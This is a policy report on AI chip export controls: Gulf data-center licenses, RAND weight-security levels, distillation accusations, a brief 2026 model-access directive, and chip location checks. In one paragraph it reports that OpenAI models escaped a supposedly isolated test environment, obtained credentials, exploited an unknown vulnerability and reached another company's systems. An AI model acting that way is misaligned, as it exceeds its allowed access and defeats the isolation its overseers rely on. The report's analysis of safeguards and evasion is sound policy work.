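| Humain, a Saudi state-owned company | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Humain |

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The licenses announced by that November were much smaller, but 35,000 GB300s still amount to 2.1 billion TPP. That is more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country, not counting what validated companies could import.

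Microsoft's arrangement is the oldest. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, with a binding security agreement that the two companies had worked out with both governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the next month that the deal could eventually involve sending model weights to the UAE. He said one option was a "vault within a vault", a separate area for the chips and weights with its own entry restrictions.

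Commerce said the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain depended on rigorous security and reporting requirements. It did not publish those requirements in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether they go beyond the 2024 program. The Diffusion Rule's standards were public, which was an advantage because anyone could read them and object, as FDD did.

American officials have worried about G42's Chinese ties for years. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting the company over its links to Huawei and other Chinese firms. G42 denied improper links. It had already begun removing Huawei equipment, and in February it said its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. FDD's concerns extend to Chinese investment in Gulf data centers and laboratories and Chinese funding for AI research at Gulf universities.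 Selling shares does not end ties through former colleagues, university partners or employees who once worked for Chinese firms.

At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle can choose who logs in to the servers, but they depend on their landlord, G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser when the deals were made. This doesn't show that the UAE intends to take anything, and the UAE has strong reasons not to, because Washington could stop further chip shipments. But that threat deters the UAE only if Washington would find out about a theft. It is also weaker protection against a Chinese intelligence officer who recruits a technician, since the UAE might not know about the recruitment.

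An American operator is safer than a local one because it can bring its own security staff and has more to lose in an American court. The safest arrangement is to keep the newest models' weights in the United States and run older or open models in the Gulf. To use the best model, Emirati customers would then have to wait slightly longer for answers and send their data abroad, which some of them can't do.

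### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo and colleagues for the research organization RAND, defines five security levels that can be used to judge how secure a site is. Each level is based on the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person for days, up to $1,000 |
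| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person for weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in a routine operation | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

If China's intelligence services made stealing an American model a top priority, only SL5 would be adequate. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Neither the 2024 program nor the Diffusion Rule guaranteed a particular RAND level. Their measures look closest to SL3, though a well-run site might do somewhat better. But FedRAMP High is a standard for unclassified data and was not designed to stop an operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars.

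The laboratories don't claim to be that secure at home either. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was meant to stop criminals, most corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended security levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do, but that doesn't show that anyone has reached those levels.

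In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment the company believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment properly. No one stole the weights, but the same kind of weak isolation would help a thief who got in.

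A foreign copy adds to the risk at home. Suppose the chance that someone steals a model in a given year is *p* at home and *q* at a foreign site, and that the two are independent. The chance of losing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the chance of theft at home (p) is 1 percent, adding a foreign site with a 10 percent chance of theft (q) raises the total risk to about 11 percent. If p is 20 percent, the same site raises the total to 28 percent. The foreign site creates nearly all the risk in the first case, but in the second the company should start by improving security at its own offices. Nobody knows the real values, but Anthropic's statements in 2025 suggest that home security was then too weak for a ban on foreign storage to solve the problem.

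### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in anywhere. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer needs only an account, so the strong model can be in any country.

DeepSeek published a demonstration of distillation in January 2025. It trained a smaller open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same starting model reached only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's solutions. Distillation doesn't give the developer the original model's weights, and the copy may be weak on subjects the developer never asked about, but it can save a lot of work.

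A report by the House Select Committee on the CCP collected the main accusations of 2026. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI said most of the hostile distillation it saw came from China and that DeepSeek had used other companies' routers to hide its traffic. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but didn't limit its complaint to China.

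Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's share is less than a fifth of the number of examples in its own demonstration, which is enough to help with particular skills but not to account for a whole model. MiniMax's share is 16 times the number in that demonstration, so it could have mattered a great deal if Anthropic identified the accounts correctly.

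The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment on Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek's researchers had responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI in a paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025. They said R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, though its underlying model had been trained on web pages that contained answers from those models. This could plausibly explain some of the evidence against R1, because OpenAI had told the committee that R1's phrasing and reasoning resembled its own models', but it would not explain fraudulent accounts. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders have not been able to examine the accusers' account records.

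Getting an account is easy even though American developers block users in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP found resellers that route requests through accounts outside the country. One, CloseAI, advertises training by distillation and counts Alibaba, Tencent and two leading universities among its customers. Resellers can normally read the prompts, and Chinese law can oblige them to cooperate with the state. The committee also argues that the state can read everything that passes through these services because state-owned telecom companies carry the traffic, but that seems too strong for encrypted traffic.

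The committee wants Congress to treat such distillation as industrial espionage and define it as a controlled technology transfer. It also wants BIS to consider adding the three companies to the Entity List. It concedes that existing law does not always clearly cover what it calls stealing. Customers pay to ask a model questions, so the offense would have to be using a false identity or breaking the contract. Developers can check customers more carefully, watch for unusual patterns and hide a model's detailed reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and a patient rival can spread its questions over more accounts.

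### The June 2026 directive

For 18 days in June 2026, the government required a license for access to AI models themselves. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company needed a license before providing either to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find software flaws and write code to exploit them.

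Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It said it disagreed with how the government had handled the matter, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. On June 26, a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5.

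Lutnick ended the directive on June 30. He wrote that, after BIS had evaluated the remaining diversion risks, "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and neither model needed a license (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide with tighter safeguards.

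The legal basis was new. Commerce cited its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, along with a rule about foreign military intelligence. Treating access as an export contradicted BIS's earlier opinions on remote use. Mayer Brown also points out that the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal removed the restriction but did not settle whether Commerce could impose it again.

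The directive was poorly suited to preventing theft. It blocked users such as a Canadian lawyer from asking Fable 5 a question, but set no standard for how Anthropic should guard the weights. It would have interrupted distillation, but only by cutting off honest customers as well. The Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights and left network access alone, which fits the risk of theft much better.

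Now that the weights classification is gone, an American company can generally decide for itself whether to store a closed model in the Gulf, unless BIS sends it a letter too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the June episode, the French president warned against building on models that another government might switch off overnight. They compare the episode with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny it GPS. A country that wants the same assurance about AI has reason to ask for model weights to be stored on its own soil, which would give thieves more places to steal them from.

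## Which checks can show that chips are where the license says?

Moving a chip leaves an empty slot in a rack, so diverting chips should be easier to detect than copying a model. Avellar and Grunewald compared ten checks that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. The checks cover where the chips are, who has them, and what they are used for.

The two researchers considered three kinds of evader: organizations linked to a state, firms that buy through shell companies, and brokers who set up a business to divert chips. They rated a check's effectiveness as high if all of these would find it difficult to evade, medium if a sophisticated evader could get around it, and low if an evader with moderate resources could. They based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests.

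| Check | What the checker uses | What it can show | Who could do it | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Licenses, invoices, shipping and warehouse records | The declared route is consistent | BIS, exporter, auditor | Relatively established | Low |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers, inventory records | The chips are there that day | BIS, auditor | Established | High |
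| Fixed video cameras | Live footage, camera certificates | The equipment is still in place | BIS, auditor | Relatively established | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | Live footage that an auditor directs | The chips are there that day | BIS, auditor | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random return request | A registry of chips and owners | The owner can produce a given chip quickly | BIS, with auditors choosing chips | Novel | High |
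| Delay measurement | The chip's secret key, response times | The chip is near a known server | Chip maker, exporter, user | Novel | High |
| Enhanced customer check | Ownership records, government lists | The buyer has no visible link to a banned party | Exporter, auditor | Established | Medium |
| Audit of customer checks | The exporter's files | The exporter did the work | Auditor, BIS | Relatively established | Medium |
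| Line-of-business check | Company filings, declared use | The order suits the buyer's business | Auditor | Relatively established | Low |
| Audit of computing capacity | Allocation logs, bills | How much computing each customer received | Cloud provider, auditor | Novel | Medium |

### Documents, inspections and cameras

An auditor can trace the documents for a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data center. The license, invoice and purchase order should name the same companies and quantities, and tracking data, air waybills and warehouse receipts should show that the goods arrived. Software could do much of this comparison. But smugglers can forge documents, and the trail is hard to follow once a foreign reseller owns the chips, because the auditor then needs access to the reseller's records. The check is mainly useful for showing whether American companies and their subsidiaries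 sold directly to prohibited customers.

An inspector who visits the data center can look at the chips but needs a list of the ones that should be there. BIS's records show total past shipments, but not what a site holds now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although data centers in the Validated End User program must keep them. Even without a list, an inspector can sometimes see that a building is too small for the servers its owner has bought.

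The inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, checking a random sample of 60 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The sample can be almost the same size for 10,000 chips as for 2,000, so the main costs are travel and staff time.

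This calculation assumes that each serial number belongs to the chip it is attached to. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case would have defeated it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment works, examine the stickers for tampering and check the identity of the person who meets them. A stronger but slower test is to turn on a chip and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside it.

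Video monitoring costs less than an on-site inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in sealed housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. A data center's cameras could sign their footage electronically, and each could be placed in view of another to catch tampering. In a remote walkthrough, the center's own staff carry the camera while an auditor makes unexpected requests, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, which make it harder to substitute AI-generated video.

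The IAEA's early inspections focused on particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake, since even a perfect video of a data center in Malaysia would not show servers resold before they arrived.

Random return requests would let BIS check chips without visiting the data center. BIS would choose a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The burden on data centers should be small, because they already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that about nine in every 2,000 needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. The method requires a central registry of chips and owners, and the receiving office would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a swapped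 label.

The high rating for return requests seems generous. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring one chip back before a 48-hour deadline. Requiring a well-known courier makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because the smuggler could carry the chip to Singapore and call the courier from there. Frequent requests for many chips at once would be harder to satisfy.

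### Who the customer is and what it runs

Finding every chip in place does not show who controls the data center. For high-risk sales, an enhanced customer check would cover the buyer's owners, directors, intended use and building addresses. The exporter would compare these with government lists, probably using commercial software that searches company records. The software can find a hidden parent company only if it appears in those records. The check also happens before the sale, so it would miss a change of ownership a year later.

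An auditor could then examine whether the exporter did these checks or avoided asking awkward questions. An exporter might leave its most suspicious customer out of the files, but BIS could often detect this by comparing the files with licenses and shipping declarations.

Checking a customer's line of business is less reliable. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips would look odd, but a smuggler can set up a company whose stated business explains the order.

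An audit of computing capacity starts with a cloud provider's bills and logs. The provider calculates a customer's total operations by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed used, the time in seconds and the number of chips. A customer that rented 700 H200s for 30 days and used 40 percent of their 16-bit speed would perform about 7 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, the customer would need more than 11 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights.

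The November 2026 rule has made such audits more useful, but its threshold of 12 million TPP limits computing power at any one moment, not the work done over time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report each customer's total computing use twice a year. That total might not show that a customer rented 2,000 H200s for one month and none for the next five, so the auditor would also need to see the daily allocations. Because a customer can also split its work among several providers, Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

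Providers can learn something about what customers use chips for without reading their data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that used signals such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. They would also do little to show whether a customer's work qualifies for the new rule's exemption for recommender systems, because developers have to train those too.

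### Accredited auditors

Many of these checks would require more staff than BIS can afford. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, an idea that Grunewald and Onni Aarne set out separately in March 2026. No such system exists yet. BIS would keep a list of approved firms, prescribe the form of their reports and give them access to the relevant shipping data. Its own officers could then concentrate on sites where an auditor found problems.

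An auditor with an office in Kuala Lumpur would know the language and local business records, and could visit more often than an American officer responsible for half a continent. But if the data center chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor may lose business, a problem also familiar in financial auditing. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself, repeating some of their inspections and dropping firms that miss obvious violations. This approach would work less well in China, where the government could keep out private auditors as easily as American officials.

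### Measuring location by delay

A delay measurement uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Light in ordinary optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. The check has three steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

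If the exchange took *t* milliseconds, the signal covered at most 200t km on its way there and back. The chip is therefore no farther away than:

200t ÷ 2 = 100t km

If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km of the server. That rules out China, since even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. In practice it would take longer, because cables rarely follow a straight line and the chip needs time to sign the number.

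A quick answer proves that a chip is near, but a slow one can have causes other than distance. A chip in Singapore might take 40 milliseconds to answer because its network is busy or its owner has added a delay. BIS should treat a slow answer as a reason to look further, not as evidence of smuggling. A smuggler gains little by slowing the answers down, as long as the rules require each chip to answer quickly at least once in a given period.

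Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also use private cables to speed up the answers. This would work if the checker had based the limit on the speed of ordinary internet traffic. For instance, a checker who assumed that only a chip within 300 km could answer in 10 milliseconds might be fooled by one 900 km away. The formula above avoids this problem because it assumes a perfect, straight cable. Radio links and some newer hollow fibers can carry signals about 50% faster than ordinary fiber, but even then a chip that answers in 3 milliseconds would be at most 450 km away.

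The secret key prevents a computer in Singapore from answering for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign it, which takes too long. The number must be new each time so that the smuggler can't collect signatures in advance. If someone extracts a chip's key, the method fails for that chip, because a cheap computer in the right city can then impersonate it. An attacker who controls the landmark server can also falsify the measurement.

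Geography also limits the method. A reply within 3 milliseconds could come from Singapore, southern Malaysia or part of Indonesia, so it cannot confirm that the chip is in the building named on its license. Measurements from several servers would narrow the area. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within 1.5 milliseconds to show that it is not across the border.

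The method also can't locate a chip before installation, because a chip in a crate or warehouse has no power or network connection. It couldn't locate the H200s that Reuters reported waiting in Hong Kong in November, for example. A registry would help if each chip had to report by a fixed date, since BIS could investigate those that didn't. By then, however, a missing chip might have been in China for months. The high rating is therefore reasonable for installed chips but too optimistic for the whole journey.

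Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the necessary firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest annual figure is slightly less than the value of the 72 servers that Malaysian customs officers stopped in June 2026.

### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia's recent chips already have unique keys, and engineers have demonstrated a basic delay check on the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. In December 2025 it also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia's monitoring software is optional, so a smuggler can choose not to install it.

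The main dispute is whether compulsory checks are feasible for the industry. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill containing the requirements, said Nvidia representatives privately disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The H100 demonstration makes his account plausible, though building a prototype is much easier than building a system that works reliably for millions of chips.

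### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to use some method of detecting diversion. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's chairman said that exporters needed confidence that the chips would not reach China's military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

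The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill on December 8. The act is one of three export control bills in the House's final version, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported the measures five days before that release, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote within days, but the act was not yet law.

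Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out detailed terms in June. The December text may differ, but the June version would work as follows:

- **Deadlines:** Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to put the requirement into force.
- **Methods:** Commerce could choose periodic on-site audits, delay measurements, or statements from a trusted company that keeps continuous control of the chips. It could also accept another method if it gave "significant confidence" that nobody had diverted them.
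- **Records:** Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information.
- **Limits:** The act would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity.
- **Waiver:** Commerce could waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness and met other conditions, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

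The Commerce Department's freedom to choose methods is the act's main strength and its main weakness. Microsoft could vouch for chips in a data center it runs itself, while a little-known operator in Malaysia might need delay checks and visits. But the department could also choose weak audits to spare the industry. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so operators could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. The act's wording would allow surprise visits but not require them.

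Rehman also considers the deadlines too long. If the act becomes law in December 2026, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027. The June version would let Commerce require stronger methods after a further study, perhaps as late as the end of 2030, when today's chips will be near the end of their useful lives. The requirement applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

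The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Those employees would write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not list inspections among their tasks, so an inspection program would need other money or outside auditors.

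### Rules built into the chip

A location check can show BIS that a chip is missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Some researchers want to design chips that stop working without permission. In one proposal, a chip would arrive with an allowance of computation that shrinks with use. To get more, the owner would request a new license, and the issuer would first check who holds the chip and where it is. The chip would accept only a license with a valid electronic signature. A smuggled chip would eventually run out of allowance.

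Ansari describes three ways of measuring how much a chip computes, which could also support such limits:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many small off-switches | Thousands of security blocks each control part of the chip | The blocks lie exposed across its surface |
| A guarantee processor | A second processor in a sealed case monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip | One successful attack defeats it, and it may slow the chip |
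| Existing counters | New software uses counters that already record a chip's operations | Owners can reach the counters through the firmware |

The off-switches would take up little space on the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use fewer than 400 million, or less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. The harder problem is protecting them from an owner who can work on the chip in a laboratory for years.

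Ansari rates on-chip measurement as "requires R&D", the third step on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began now, that would be between 2032 and 2034. Ansari also warns that these methods are practical only while a few companies make most advanced chips, and that this period may be ending. An off-switch in Nvidia's chips would matter much less if China could make enough of its own.

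Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go well beyond the Chip Security Act. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the license would be checked before the chip could connect.

Critics of such features worry most about security. Anyone who stole the signing key could unlock smuggled chips and perhaps switch off lawful ones. A fault in the licensing system could also stop lawful users' servers, such as a hospital's. Delay checks carry less risk because the chip only has to reply to a query, but they still need a connection between the chip and an outside server, which a data center guarding valuable models may want to close. A record of every chip's location would also attract spies. The June version of the act would make Commerce study whether stronger methods introduce new vulnerabilities. Buyers in China already suspect American chips of containing hidden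 controls.

It is hard to justify taking that risk for an off-switch before trying cheaper checks. For the next few years, Commerce would probably gain more from a registry and mandatory delay checks, which can work on existing chips.

### Combining the checks

Avellar and Grunewald recommend continuous delay checks, occasional video checks, and visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. They would check customers before the sale and documents during shipping, when delay checks don't work.

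Combining weak checks can have a worthwhile effect. Suppose one check catches 10 percent of diversions and another catches 15 percent. If they fail for unrelated reasons, together they catch:

1 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 23.5 percent

A smuggler who gains $10 million from success and loses $40 million if caught would be deterred once the chance of being caught reached 20 percent. Neither check reaches that level alone, but the two together would. The benefit of combining them is smaller if one trick can defeat both. A convincing fake data center might fool both a camera and an inspector, but it would not help a chip in Shenzhen respond to a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds. BIS should therefore choose checks that depend on different evidence.

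Location checks address the loss of chips, and audits of computing capacity address part of the loss through remote access. None of the ten checks would detect the theft of know-how or model weights. An engineer can memorize a foundry's process settings, or an intruder can copy a model, without moving any chip or delaying its response to a location check.

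## Why do buyers suspect that the chips spy on them?

Location checks and off-switches would let the United States keep some control over chips after they are sold. Chinese officials have cited American proposals for such features as a reason to suspect the chips Nvidia already sells. Nobody has publicly shown that those chips contain a tracker or a backdoor, but the suspicion has helped Beijing justify discouraging purchases.

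### The summons over the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for China. The US government had agreed earlier that month to let H20 sales resume.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator's evidence was that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". The statement included no test results and identified no suspicious part or code in the H20.

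The regulator was right that some Americans wanted such features. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and the White House's AI Action Plan had just recommended exploring location checks. But this is evidence about future chips, because the bill's supporters would have had much less reason to demand a new law if the H20 had already been reporting its location to Washington.

Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors that could switch on cameras and microphones. An AI chip in a data center has no camera or microphone, but a backdoor could still be valuable to a spy because the chip processes whatever users send to a model.

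A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a company under the laws involved at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much greater threat. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became cautious about buying them.

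State media added to the pressure. News outlets worldwide reported that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had published a commentary asking how it could trust Nvidia. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the piece had appeared only on the newspaper's WeChat commentary account, under a young commentator's name. It read the post as an attempt to make Nvidia uncomfortable, not as a formal statement of the leadership's view. A social media account tied to the state broadcaster went further and alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Sun Malaysia. The account also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly.

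Nvidia denied the accusation on the day of the summons. In a blog post that August titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia directed the "should not" at policymakers in Washington, and compared a built-in off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The denial comes from Nvidia itself, which had a large market to lose. Nvidia also can't fully vouch for what happens to a server after it leaves the factory. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and added surveillance devices. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some server shipments that they thought smugglers might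 divert to China. A Chinese buyer could therefore believe Nvidia's denial and still suspect that someone had tampered with the server on its way to them.

### Four things that the accusation mixes together

Tracking, shutdown, and "vulnerabilities and backdoors" differ in what they let an outsider do and in whether the owner knows about them, but the Chinese statement presents them as one problem.

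| Feature | What it allows | Do present Nvidia AI chips have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Location report | An outsider learns roughly where the chip is | Only as an option: Nvidia offers monitoring software that customers choose to install |
| Remote shutdown | An outsider stops the chip or slows it down | No public evidence of one |
| Secret backdoor | An outsider reads data or takes control without the owner's knowledge | No public evidence of one, but outsiders can't rule it out |
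| Ordinary flaw | Whoever finds the mistake can exploit it until someone fixes it | Yes |

Ordinary security flaws are common. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia software that many cloud providers use to run customers' programs on its chips. A malicious customer could have used it to break out of its own area of a server and take over the whole machine. Nvidia issued a fix. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the flaw, but an intelligence service that found it first could have used it much like a backdoor. Accusations of backdoors are hard to settle partly because a deliberate weakness can look like a mistake.

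It is hard to prove that a chip has no backdoor. A hidden circuit might need only a few thousand of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H200 chip. Nvidia can also change the firmware after a buyer has inspected it.

A chip feature can be dangerous even when it is publicly known. In 1993 the US government openly promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. The next year, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access. The chip checked the data needed for that access with only a 16-bit code, so a user could expect to find fake data that the chip would accept after about 65,000 tries. Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning against building controls into chips. The example is more relevant to an off-switch than to a location check, which doesn't need a key to the customer's data.

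### Security or protection for Chinese chipmakers?

Beijing's restrictions on American AI chips continued after the summons, and officials relaxed them only partly in 2026:

- **August 2025:** Chinese authorities discourage companies from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).
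- **September 2025:** The Financial Times reports that the internet regulator has told large technology companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.
- **November 2025:** Reuters reports that China has banned foreign AI chips from new data centers that receive state money.
- **January 2026:** In the week that BIS eases its policy on the H200, Reuters reports that Chinese customs officials have said the chip may not enter.
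- **July 2026:** Officials tell Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they may buy some H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).
- **August 2026:** ByteDance and Tencent have received 10,000 H200s each, as Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, reports from the Financial Times.
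- **September 2026:** The government signals that it may also allow a new Nvidia chip for professional workstations, according to Liu, in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on US technology.

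The Bloomberg article in the Straits Times gives two motives for the restrictions, concern about cybersecurity and concern that American chips would hinder China's own chip industry. The August 2025 guidance fits the first motive well, because a backdoor would do the most harm in government work. The July 2026 terms fit the second better. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts told Feng that the aim was to ease a shortage of computing power for training while domestic chipmakers caught up. The lack of a comparable Huawei chip would not make a backdoor in an H200 any less dangerous, though it might lead officials to accept the risk.

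*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance also has to stay outside the mainland. This requirement reserves the domestic market for Chinese suppliers. It does much less for data security, because Tencent's data would be just as exposed to a backdoor in a foreign data center.

Protecting Chinese chipmakers probably explains most of the limits on quantity, but that protection is also a kind of security policy. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. A Chinese company that relied on the chip had good reason to worry about its supply, even if it was certain that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

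Chinese companies seem less afraid of the chips than their government is. Exporters asked BIS for permission to send almost 950,000 chips to Alibaba and its affiliates alone, and other buyers pay smugglers for chips without a reliable warranty. This demand doesn't prove that the chips are safe, because a company gets the whole benefit of a faster chip but would bear only part of the harm if a foreign intelligence service disrupted China's data centers.

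### How safeguards can cost sales

Some of the safeguards that reassure Washington give Chinese buyers real reason for concern. The H20 backdoor is only alleged, but the list of remote users required for an H200 license does give the U.S. government commercial information. A buyer who remembers the Snowden documents may also see the compulsory laboratory tests in the United States as a chance to tamper with the chips.

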